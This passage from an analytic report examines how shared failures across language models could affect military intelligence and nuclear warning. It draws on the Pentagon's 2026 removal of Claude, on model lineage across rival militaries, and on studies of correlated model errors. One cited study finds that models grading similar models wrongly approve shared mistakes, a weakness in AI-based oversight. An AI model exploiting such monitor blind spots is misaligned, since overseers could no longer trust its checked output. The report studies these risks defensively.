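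A contested conversation between Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is somewhat more informative. Michael asked whether the military could use Claude to help stop missiles heading for the United States. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates the exchange to early December 2025, while *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, puts it in January. A defence official claimed that Amodei in effect told the Pentagon to call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

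Both sides were arguing about permission, but the exchange shows that a senior official thought the right to use a general-purpose model in the half-hour after a launch was worth securing. In earlier descriptions of the warning chain, narrow software does this job.

Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, has spoken about AI in general terms. In an October 2024 speech, its then commander, General Cotton, said the command was exploring AI to speed up decisions in NC3 and that AI must never make those decisions, but he did not name a model. The public contract details are about narrow tools, such as Northrop Grumman's software for reducing false missile tracks. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, but those laboratories design and maintain warheads and do not watch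 for attacks.

Secrecy makes this absence of evidence hard to interpret. The Pentagon would probably not announce that a language model was preparing briefings for nuclear commanders, and it might not consider such a model part of NC3. A senior defence official reaffirmed to the Washington Post the policy of keeping a human "in the loop" on decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that policy would not prevent a model from preparing the briefings.

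### When several tools lose the same supplier

Several tools can also fail because the model they share becomes unavailable. This too is a common-mode failure, and the Anthropic dispute nearly caused one.

The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It said publicly that it could not in good conscience accept the Pentagon's terms. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The phase-out was to take six months. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, 28 February.

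Anthropic, the banned supplier, said the Pentagon used its technology to analyse intelligence, plan operations and conduct cyberwarfare. Contractors had also built it into their own products, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) points out that users might not know which ones. Software companies buy from and partner with one another, so an application can depend on Claude even if Claude isn't named anywhere a user would look. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors to search their systems for Anthropic products and report back by 1 August. A customer that has to search for one supplier's products cannot know beforehand whether two of its tools share a model.

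Hegseth's six-month deadline would have fallen on 27 August. A memo of 6 March set a 180-day deadline of 2 September, and a memo of 2 April restarted the count, moving the deadline to 29 September. The April memo was nearly identical to the March one but no longer described Anthropic as an unacceptable risk. The Air Force did not issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until 21 May.

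People disagree about how hard the replacement was. Sankar said it had no operational impact, but his company, Palantir, sells the ability to switch between models. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* says that swapping models on a classified network takes minutes, while retraining users takes much longer. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to begin moving operations in Iran to a replacement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

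On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved, and Maven "months ago". But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the Pentagon was still using Claude for intelligence gathering and operations against Iran in the last days of September, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Both accounts could be true if the remaining work was outside Maven. On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Claude. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, took the delay as a sign that these models are "not just plug and play".

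The tools stayed in service because the Pentagon kept using Claude during a war after officially calling it an unacceptable risk. It did so in 2026 even though it had months to decide, the supplier offered to help with the move, and the objection to the model had nothing to do with its accuracy. The government would face a harder choice if, during a crisis, testers found a serious flaw in a model that most intelligence tools relied on. It would have to work either with a model it distrusted or without its usual tools.

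Anthropic also could not have switched Claude off. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company has no access to its models once they are running in a national security system. Its usage rules for the Pentagon were contractual, and it had no technical means to enforce them. In August the court ruled that the measures against Anthropic were illegal.

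On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington refused to overturn a separate designation under another law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the judges relied partly on the fact that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The same concern applies to the replacements, because their suppliers also update their models. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and in mid-November the government was urging the court not to, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

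Having several suppliers is a good defence against losing one of them, because an adequate second model can replace the first even if both make identical mistakes. Protecting against a shared misreading is harder, because the second model has to be right when the first is wrong.

### China

Chinese military writing and procurement documents mention several general-purpose models. Reuters reported in November 2024 on a paper by researchers, some of them at the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, who had adapted Meta's Llama 2 into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. They fine-tuned a small version of the model on about 100,000 military dialogue records. Meta said the use was unauthorised and the model outdated. The paper shows that the researchers wanted to adapt the model and were able to, but it does not show that any military unit used ChatBIT.

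DeepSeek now appears more often. An American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was mentioned more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese military and its suppliers. Reuters could not verify this, and the official had an obvious interest in making the claim. Reuters later examined Chinese tenders and patents itself, and in October 2025 it reported finding a dozen military tenders from that year that referred to DeepSeek and only one that referred to Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. A tender is a request, so some of these systems may never have been built or may use a different model.

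The security company Recorded Future concluded in June 2025 that the Chinese military was probably already using generative AI for intelligence work and had adapted both foreign and Chinese models for it. This is the Chinese activity most similar to the use of Claude on Maven. It also suggests that China, like the United States, may have many tools built on the same model, in its case DeepSeek.

None of this concerns launch warning. The large study of Chinese military requests for AI also found none for nuclear decisions, although the most sensitive contracts are presumably the least likely to be public. China's newer nuclear command network has less old equipment that would make a language model hard to add, but it is not known whether its designers want to use one.

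### Russia, Britain, France and others

The Russian evidence is much thinner. The best-documented case is LAMEHUG, a malicious program that Ukraine's national cyber response team described in July 2025. It sent written instructions to a Qwen model on a public website and received back commands to run on the infected computer. The team attributed it with moderate confidence to a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. If the attribution is right, at least one Russian military unit relied on a Chinese open-weight model. Some Russian civilian developers also rely on such models, including T-Bank, which built its T-pro language model on Qwen. There seems to be no public evidence about language models in Russian nuclear warning, and little about which ones Russian intelligence analysts use.

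Britain gets much of its launch warning from the United States, and its own large radar, at Fylingdales in Yorkshire, is part of the American network. The British defence ministry announced a partnership with Palantir in September 2025, and NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven system for its operations command the same year. Officers from NATO's three nuclear-armed members may therefore look at the same platform when they compare assessments. Their tools may still run on different language models, since Maven can support several.

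In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement with Mistral, a French developer. The agreement was also open to related public bodies, including the atomic energy commission, whose military division designs French warheads. As with Los Alamos, this links the developer to nuclear weapons but not to nuclear warning.

The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the military of Israel, which most experts believe has nuclear weapons, had steeply increased its use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI after the attack of October 2023. The article includes a real case of a kind of error discussed only as a hypothetical earlier in this report. An Israeli intelligence officer described a machine translation that confused two meanings of an Arabic word, "payment" and a part of a grenade launcher. The people who checked the translation missed the error at first. The officer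 did not say which model made it.

Little is public about general-purpose models in the Indian, Pakistani or North Korean armed forces, and nothing firm connects any of them to warning.

### Links between rivals' models

Two models are most closely related when one was built from the other's weights or both were built from a third model's. They are less closely related when both were distilled from the same "teacher" model, meaning that each was trained on the teacher's outputs and took on some of its behaviour. Such models can resemble each other even if their developers had no contact. The loosest link is training on the same public text.

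Chinese and American military models have both been built on Llama, but they don't share weights. A few days after the ChatBIT story, Meta said it would let American national security agencies and their contractors use Llama, and the contractor Scale AI released Defense Llama, a military version for planning and intelligence work. ChatBIT used Llama 2 and Defense Llama used Llama 3. Meta trained the two generations separately, although much of their training text was probably the same.

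DeepSeek and Nvidia provide a closer link. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also released smaller models, including a 70-billion-parameter version made by training Meta's Llama 3.3 on R1's answers. A few weeks later, according to the South China Morning Post, a hospital belonging to the Chinese military's Central Theatre Command said it was installing "R1-70B" to help its doctors. The only R1 model of that size is the one based on Llama. Nvidia built one of its 2025 Nemotron models from the same Llama 3.3 and, according to its technical report, also used R1 as a teacher. The Chinese and American models therefore started from the same weights and shared a teacher.

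That relationship is firm because both developers published it. The military connection is weaker, because use in a hospital is weak evidence of use in an intelligence office, and Sankar did not say which Nemotron the Pentagon uses. Nvidia trained its later Nemotron models from scratch, so they do not inherit Llama's weights. However, Nvidia's documentation lists text generated by DeepSeek and Qwen models in their training data, so the link through a teacher model remains.

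The better-known claims about distillation are that Chinese companies distilled American models, and the accused companies dispute them. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and it repeated the accusation in a February 2026 memo to a congressional committee. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

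DeepSeek gave its fullest answer on whether it had trained on OpenAI's outputs in the peer-reviewed paper on R1, which *Nature* published in September 2025. It denied doing so deliberately, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that its model might have learned from them indirectly. Whether the copying was deliberate matters a great deal in a dispute about intellectual property but less for correlated errors, because a model can pick up a mistaken association from an answer whether its developer took the answer on purpose or found it on a website. The amount of this text would matter, but neither company has shown how much there was.

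Anthropic's accusation includes more figures, but it may be less relevant to nuclear warning. By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek, which appears repeatedly in Chinese military tenders, accounted for about 150,000 of the exchanges, less than 1%. Most of the rest went to MiniMax. Much of the alleged copying targeted coding and the use of software tools, which would not obviously teach a model to interpret a missile unit's exercise. Anthropic also supports tighter limits on chip exports to China and has published only a summary of its evidence. The Pentagon says it no longer uses Claude, so any resemblance to Claude now matters less for overlap with American military tools than a resemblance to ChatGPT would.

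Shared training data is the most certain link between the models, but also the hardest to measure. Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, supplied most of the raw text for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, and DeepSeek used it for its first large language model. Developers now say much less about their data, but few could train a model without the public web. Chinese developers, however, use more Chinese text and must follow state rules on political content. Their models may therefore give unusual answers on topics such as Taiwan, one of the more likely subjects of a crisis between China and the United States.

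| Link | Grade | Evidence for the link | Military use on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 in ChatBIT, Llama 3 in Defense Llama | Same developer, probably shared data | Firm | Research in China, a product offered in the United States |
| DeepSeek's R1-70B and a 2025 Nemotron | Shared weights and shared teacher | Firm | A Chinese military hospital; the American version is unknown |
| DeepSeek or Qwen text in later Nemotron models | Shared teacher | Firm, from Nvidia | Likely, but the versions are unknown |
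| OpenAI's outputs in DeepSeek's models | Shared teacher if deliberate, otherwise shared data | Indirect link acknowledged, deliberate copying disputed | Likely |
| Claude's outputs in Chinese models | Shared teacher | Alleged, with partial evidence | The Pentagon says it has stopped using Claude |
| Public web text | Shared data | Nearly certain, amount unknown | Very likely |

The strongest links are in open-weight models, whose developers tend to publish what they started from. Militaries like these models because they can run them on their own classified computers without depending on a supplier's goodwill. The Pentagon's move to Nemotron makes sense as protection against another dispute like the one with Anthropic, but it may also have brought a model that learned partly from DeepSeek and Qwen into American military systems.

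## How often different models make the same mistake

Two models that share a developer, teacher model or training text may make the same mistakes, but only testing can show whether they do. No public study appears to have measured correlated error in a nuclear warning system. The closest measurements come from civilian tests, in which researchers mostly gave dozens or hundreds of models exam questions with known answers.

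Such tests can measure how often both models are wrong, and how often they give the same answer when both are wrong. If one model mistakes a rival's missile exercise for preparations for war and another mistakes it for a permanent move to a new base, their disagreement gives an analyst a reason to look at the pictures. The analyst would not have that reason if both models reported preparations for war. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether an attack is under way, two wrong answers are always the same, so tests need to measure only how often both models are wrong.

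Models that rarely all fail on the same question can still often choose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested language models on legal questions. All of the models failed together on only 1.6% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

### The same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often each pair of models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The data come from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on thousands of questions in subjects such as law, history and computer science.

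| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option, average pair | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The last column shows how often two models would agree if each picked at random among the wrong options. This rate is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while those on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, have four. Every pair on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

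Even models with nothing in common could agree more often than random picking would predict, because exam writers try to make some wrong options tempting. If 70% of the wrong answers to a four-option question go to one option, 20% to another and 10% to the last, two unrelated readers who both answer wrongly will pick the same option 54% of the time, not far below HELM's 60%. So some of the agreement probably comes from the questions and would appear among people too.

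If a government's tools agreed on a false report, the remedy would depend partly on why they agreed. A human linguist might catch a mistake peculiar to language models, but could easily make one that any reader is prone to.

Kim and colleagues then fitted a regression, which estimates how much each feature of a pair adds to its agreement when the other features stay the same. For HELM, the result was

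agreement = 0.602 + 0.022D + 0.055A₁ + 0.054A₂ + 0.026A₁A₂

where D is 1 if the models have the same developer and 0 if not. A₁ and A₂ are the two models' accuracies, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. Two average models from different developers would agree on about 60% of their joint errors. If both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they would agree on about 74%. Having the same developer would add only two percentage points.

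On Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 points higher for models from the same developer and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. Raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation added about 5 points. Models of similar size also agreed more. The regression accounts for 61% of the variation between pairs on HELM and 34% on Hugging Face, so much of the variation has other causes.

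This makes a model's lineage less informative than it might seem. American and Chinese models that share a teacher model may agree somewhat more than unrelated ones, but unrelated models already give many of the same wrong answers. Near-copies agree much more often. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of them probably built from the other, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong.

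Kim and colleagues also found that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of all the questions, and gave the same answer on 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. Separately trained models would be very unlikely to match so closely, so an undisclosed link seems probable, though nobody has confirmed one. A procurement office that bought both for the sake of diversity would have got almost the same errors from each.

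Many intelligence questions lack the definite answers that exam questions have. Kim and colleagues tested a task that relies more on judgement. They had 20 models score how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared some of the scores with human ratings. For two typical models, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of this correlation may reflect the raters' quirks, since one odd human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

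### Whether better models are more alike

The link between accuracy and agreement is the most worrying of these results, because militaries want the most accurate models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar link with a different measure. Theirs counts all agreement, including on right answers, and then removes what chance would produce. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions, so raw agreement makes any two good models look similar. The measure is

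similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how much two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. A similarity of 0 therefore means the pair agree no more than that, and 1 means they always agree. The measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so two models that choose the same wrong option count as less similar if one is certain of it and the other only just prefers it.

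Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models were more similar to each other. Goel and colleagues doubt this is because good models fail only on questions that are hard for every model, since similarity rose only slightly with difficulty. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which include most models that an office would use.

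Goel and colleagues also tested something close to one AI tool checking another. Nine models graded the written answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller model in its own family as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, though the Llama model did clearly better on the multiple-choice version of the test. Across all the graders, scores rose with the similarity between grader and model, even after allowing for accuracy. This is probably because a grader that makes the same mistake as the model will mark the wrong answer as correct.

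These results all come from models released in early 2025 or before. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5. The models chose the better of two responses to a prompt, so any two models that chose wrongly on the same pair made the same mistake. Across 400 choices, these three models had an average error correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open-weight models that were much less accurate.

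The developer again made little difference. In the same test, the errors of three of Google's Gemini models correlated at 0.40, while those of leading models from different developers correlated at 0.42. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, a preprint from the company KAIKAKU, Chen (2026) found correlations of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 across them on an easier mix of questions. On harder questions, the correlations were 0.40 within families and 0.38 across them.

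In Hossain and colleagues' test, pairs that combined a leading model with a small one had an error correlation of only 0.07. This is partly because a model that is wrong 8% of the time can't share most of the errors of one that is wrong 34% of the time. But 0.07 is still well below the maximum correlation possible with those error rates, which is about 0.41.

At least one study found only a weak correlation between the errors of its two best models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared ten models on 62 tasks and found one group whose errors correlated at 0.90 on average. But the correlation between the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, was only 0.12, and the paper treats their error patterns as independent. Sixty-two tasks are not many, but the result suggests that the best models' tendency to make similar mistakes has exceptions, and that a pair may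 look independent on one kind of task and closely matched on another.

### Correcting for tempting answers

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, addressed the problem of tempting options more directly. They tested 38 models (703 pairs) on ten sets of questions. Because a model may change its answer, they asked each question five times, which gives 25 pairs of answers to compare per question for any two models.

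Suppose one model gives wrong option B three times and the right answer twice, and the other gives B four times and the right answer once. In 12 of the 25 possible pairings of their answers, both models give the same wrong answer. Tieman and Markou exclude the two pairings in which both are right, so the score for this question is 12 out of 23, or 52%. They pool the pairings from all the questions in a set to get the two models' observed rate of correlated failure.

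Next they estimate what chance would produce. If the two models are wrong at rates p₁ and p₂, the expected rate is

expected = h × p₁p₂ ÷ (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

If two models' errors are independent, the fraction is the probability that both are wrong given that at least one is. The number h is the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. Tieman and Markou estimate h from the other 36 models, so a wrong option that they all tend to choose raises the expected rate. They then subtract the expected rate from the observed rate and divide by the largest possible excess, as Goel and colleagues do.

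For example, if each model is wrong 30% of the time and h is 0.5, the expected rate of shared failure is about 9%. An observed rate of 25% then gives a corrected score of about 0.18. A score of 0 would mean no more shared failure than expected by chance.

The correction makes the comparison between pairs fairer, but it discounts shared errors that a government would care about. If every language model gives the same wrong answer, h is high and the corrected score treats much of the agreement as expected, even though the same error in two warning-system tools would still be a common-mode failure.

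Tieman and Markou then tried to predict which pairs of models fail together. They collected about 190,000 answers to open-ended prompts unrelated to the test questions and ran them through a compression program, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If two models write in similar patterns, their answers compress better together than apart. Character frequencies also affect compression, so they repeated the measurement on scrambled answers and kept only the difference in patterns that those frequencies could not explain.

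By this measure, the average corrected score fell by nearly half, from 0.167 for the least diverse pairs to 0.086 for the most diverse. The score barely varied with how much the pairs' answers differed in meaning, at 0.141 at one end and 0.139 at the other. Two tools that phrase a briefing differently, or even emphasise different points, are therefore not necessarily more independent. Even the most diverse pairs failed together more often than chance would predict.

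The relationship is fairly weak. After allowing for accuracy and meaning, the rank correlation between diversity and correlated failure was −0.22. The correlation was negative on all ten sets of questions, but on six of them the margin of error included zero. The result also depends on the scrambling step. Without it, greater compression distance went with slightly more correlated failure. Even so, the method needs only a model's outputs, so a military could try it on tools whose suppliers won't disclose what they built them from.

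Tieman and Markou acknowledge that their score combines how often two models are wrong on the same questions with how often they choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A pair can score highly because of either or both.

### Fewer joint failures, with more overlap

If better models share more of their errors, it might seem that improving them makes a warning system less safe. That doesn't follow, because better models also make fewer errors. The rate at which two equally accurate models are both wrong is

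joint error = ε × c

where ε is one model's error rate and c is the chance that the second is wrong when the first is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the error rate falls from 10% to 2% while c rises from 40% to 70%. Joint errors then fall from 4% to 1.4%. They would have fallen even if the better models had shared every error, because c can't exceed 100% and the joint rate can't exceed 2%.

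The better pair of models makes fewer errors, but they are harder to notice because the two models disagree in a smaller share of those cases. With the older pair, at least one model is wrong on 16% of questions, and in three-quarters of those cases the other is right, so a user sees a conflict. With the better pair, at least one is wrong on 2.6% of questions, and a user sees a conflict in fewer than half of those cases.

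Anyone who assumes that the models' errors are independent will also underestimate the joint error rate by a larger factor for the better pair. For the older pair, multiplying the error rates gives a joint rate of 1%, a quarter of the real one. For the better pair it gives 0.04%, too low by a factor of 35. A government might calculate that its new tools would fail together once in 2,500 cases when the real figure was about once in 71.

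*Three Ceilings* (2026), a theoretical paper on markets for expert services, describes the same process by dividing error into a part that models share and a part specific to each model. If progress removes specific errors faster than shared ones, the shared portion of error rises while total error falls. The paper assumes how total error changes over time to study the relative sizes of the two parts, so it is not evidence of how fast either part shrinks.

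Hossain and colleagues measured error rates and correlations that allow a rough check. The formula used earlier for two governments' misreadings, p² + ρp(1−p), converts these into rates of joint error, assuming the models within each group are equally accurate.

| | Invented, older | Invented, better | Small open-weight models | GPT, Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model is wrong | 10% | 2% | 34% | 8% |
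| Second is wrong if the first is | 40% | 70% | 47% | 60% |
| Both are wrong | 4% | 1.4% | 16% | 4.8% |
| Share of cases with any error in which both err | 25% | 54% | 31% | 42% |

The measured pairs of models follow the same pattern as the invented example, with less joint error and more overlap. Hossain and colleagues report that the leading models made joint errors 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

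Progress helped much less on a second set of 300 choices, about which of two responses people would prefer when safety was at issue. The leading models were right 71% of the time and the small ones 65%, but the leading models' errors had a correlation of 0.60, against 0.29 for the small ones. By the same calculation, the leading models were both wrong about 21% of the time and the small ones about 19%. That gap is too small to mean much, but the leading models' higher accuracy did not visibly reduce joint failure. Judging a rival's intentions is probably more like this kind of question than one with a clear answer.

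The earlier examples set β, the fraction of failures with a shared cause, at 0.1 for illustration. Fitting the beta-factor model to the leading models' results on the first set gives about 0.58, so 0.1 no longer looks pessimistic. Nobody knows whether β would be similar for translating intercepts or reading satellite pictures, where the models' error rates would also be different.

### Wrong answer keys and guessing

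Another, less alarming explanation for the similarity of good models is that some test questions have the wrong answer marked as correct. Good models will all give the right answer to these questions and be marked wrong. If two questions in 100 have a wrong answer key, they make up about 6% of the apparent errors of a model that gets 30% of the other questions wrong, but about 40% for a model that gets only 3% of the others wrong. Apparent agreement on errors would therefore rise with accuracy even if the models' real mistakes were unrelated.

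Hossain and colleagues tested whether wrong reference answers affected the correlation for their open-weight models by deliberately reversing up to 10% of those answers. The correlation barely changed, but these models made so many errors of their own that a few wrong reference answers could have little effect. The leading models were both wrong on the same question less than 5% of the time, so if 4% of the reference answers were wrong, those mistakes could account for most of the models' joint errors.

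In a small experiment in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models all got the same six of 46 graduate-level science questions wrong. Possible causes included shared misconceptions and faulty questions. The models were also confident in the wrong answers they shared, so a user could not have relied on low confidence as a warning.

A preference for certain answer letters can also create agreement on multiple-choice tests. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that this preference was the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from overall skill. When Ali reordered the options, the errors followed the letter. The pattern depended mostly on one very small model, so it is unlikely to explain agreement among the best models, but it may inflate agreement figures that include many weak ones.

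Multiple-choice questions can also hide joint failure, because a model that can't work out the answer will still sometimes pick it by chance. If 52 models all guessed at random on a four-option question, the chance of all being wrong would be less than one in a million. Chen gave 52 models 130 multiple-choice science questions and found none that every model got wrong. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and asked for written answers, there were ten (12.7%) that every model got wrong.

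The subject matter was the same, so the format seems to have caused the difference. But Chen used a panel of five language models to grade the written answers, and those models may also share errors. An intelligence summary is a written answer, so the multiple-choice results could overstate the chance that at least one of several tools will get the facts right.

### More than two models

How often pairs of models fail together is also a poor guide to how often larger groups do. For example, three models might each be wrong half the time, with every pair wrong together a quarter of the time, as independence would predict. Those rates are consistent with all three failing together a quarter of the time, if the number of models in error is always one or three, or never, if it is always zero or two.

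Chen proves the general version of this and finds that it matters in practice. On competition mathematics problems requiring written answers, all 67 models tested failed on 17 of 330 (5.2%). A statistical model with one hidden factor, like the one Turkmen and colleagues used, predicted 2.1% from the correlations between pairs. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but the excess suggests that some questions make every model fail at once, in addition to hard questions making each model more likely to fail. Chen also tested 18 models on 63 very hard programming problems, and all of them failed on five.

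In the mathematics test, the gap between prediction and result grew with the number of models, from none for pairs to a factor of about 2.5 for all 67. The gap would therefore probably be small for a leader who receives reports from four tools, but a government could confirm this only by testing all four on the same cases and counting the cases that all four got wrong.

### The distance from exams to warning

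An exam question contains what a knowledgeable person needs to answer it, but an intelligence report may leave out the decisive fact or include a false one, which can mislead even very different models. Exams also mainly test settled knowledge, while warning requires a judgement about what will happen. Models' forecasting errors seem to be closely related too, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026).

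None of these tests used sensor data, so agreement between language models does not indicate how often one of them would fail together with a program that classifies infrared signatures.

Nobody was trying to deceive the models in these tests, also. A rival who deliberately looks for a mistake the models share needs to find only one, so an average rate of joint error offers little reassurance against that threat.

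## Whether models misjudge forecasts and crises in the same direction

Analysts who warn of war estimate how likely an attack is and what the rival will do next, and nobody can check their estimates at the time. The direction of an error matters as well as its frequency. Two tools that err in opposite directions will at least disagree, but two that both overestimate the chance of an attack will support a false alarm, and two that both underestimate it will miss a real attack.

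Researchers have tested language models on forecasts of real events, which can be checked against known outcomes, and in simulated crises. The simulations mainly show what models choose to do, not whether they read the evidence correctly. A model advising a government could correctly identify a rival's military exercise and still recommend too forceful a response.

### Forecasts of real events

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The events had already happened or failed to happen, so each forecast had a signed error:

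error = forecast − outcome

A forecast's error is the probability it gave minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% for an event that never happened therefore has an error of +0.8. The correlation between models' errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

Some questions dated back to 2019, so the models might have learned the outcomes in training. The study flagged 154 questions on which all three models were more than 95% sure of the right answer. Removing them only changed the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78. This filter would miss an answer that had leaked to only one model, and it probably removed some questions that were simply easy. But leaked answers push a model towards the truth, so they are an unlikely source of shared mistakes.

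The calculation itself is a bigger problem, because every model's error subtracts the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and each picks a random number between 0 and 1 for every question, and half the events happen. Their forecasts are unrelated, but the correlation between their errors is

variance of outcome ÷ (variance of outcome + variance of forecast) = 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75

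Two blind guessers would therefore appear about as correlated as Gemini and GPT-4o. The baseline is lower for forecasters who can tell likely events from unlikely ones, as these models partly could, so some of the measured correlation is probably real, though it is hard to tell how much. A cleaner test would compare the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that did not, so that the outcome could not create a correlation.

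The study compares its result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, not these questions. People's errors on these questions would also be correlated in part because they are measured against the same outcomes, so the comparison may exaggerate how much more alike the models' errors are than people's.

On average, all three models overestimated the chance that the event would happen, GPT-4o by 12 percentage points, Claude by 7 and Gemini by 14. An event on Metaculus could as easily be a ceasefire as an invasion, so this is a tendency to expect that something will happen, not specifically an attack. If the same tendency applied when the models judged whether a rival was about to strike, all three would lean towards a false alarm.

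Such errors would do more harm if people adopted them. The study compared the Metaculus crowd's forecasts on 179 questions shortly before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 with its forecasts on the same questions the following February. The crowd's forecasts moved slightly towards the models', but they also moved towards the eventual outcomes. After allowing for that, the study found no clear sign that the models had separately influenced the crowd.

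This is weak evidence that people resist the models' errors. If the true effect was as small as the estimate, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting it. By February, ChatGPT had been available for about two months and the three models in the study did not exist yet, so the test could detect only biases that those models shared with ChatGPT's first version. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled. An office that requires staff to run their work through AI would probably be more exposed to the models' errors.

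### What ten copies are worth

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger group of models would make up for their similarity. In a prediction market, traders buy shares in the answer they expect to be right, and the price serves as the group's estimate of the probability that the answer is right. The traders were ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. They chose between a right and a wrong answer to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The correlation between two copies' errors averaged 0.70.

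A standard formula turns this correlation into an effective number of forecasters. Suppose there are N forecasters, each one's error has variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The error of their average forecast then has variance

σ² × (1 + (N−1)ρ) ÷ N

For M independent forecasters, the variance would be σ² ÷ M. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that would do as well:

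M = N ÷ (1 + (N−1)ρ)

For ten copies with a correlation of 0.70, M is 10 ÷ 7.3, or about 1.4. As N grows, M approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand copies would be equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market results roughly matched the formula. Accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% as the number of traders rose from 5 to 40, while one copy alone was right 70% of the time.

Begin and colleagues then compared four small open-weight models from different developers, each answering alone.

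| Models compared | Error correlation | Ten forecasters are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of Mistral | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| Copies of GLM-4 | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Copies of Qwen2.5 | 0.61 | 1.5 |
| Copies of Llama 3.1 | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| Copies of the same model, average | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Different models, average | 0.40 | 2.2 |

Using different models helped, but ten forecasters were still equivalent to only about two independent ones. By the same formula, four reports from copies of one model would give a leader the equivalent of 1.3 independent reports, and reports from four different models would give 1.8. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives a figure of 1.3 for its three models. The formula gives about 1.2, but this estimate relies on the correlation that the shared outcome inflates.

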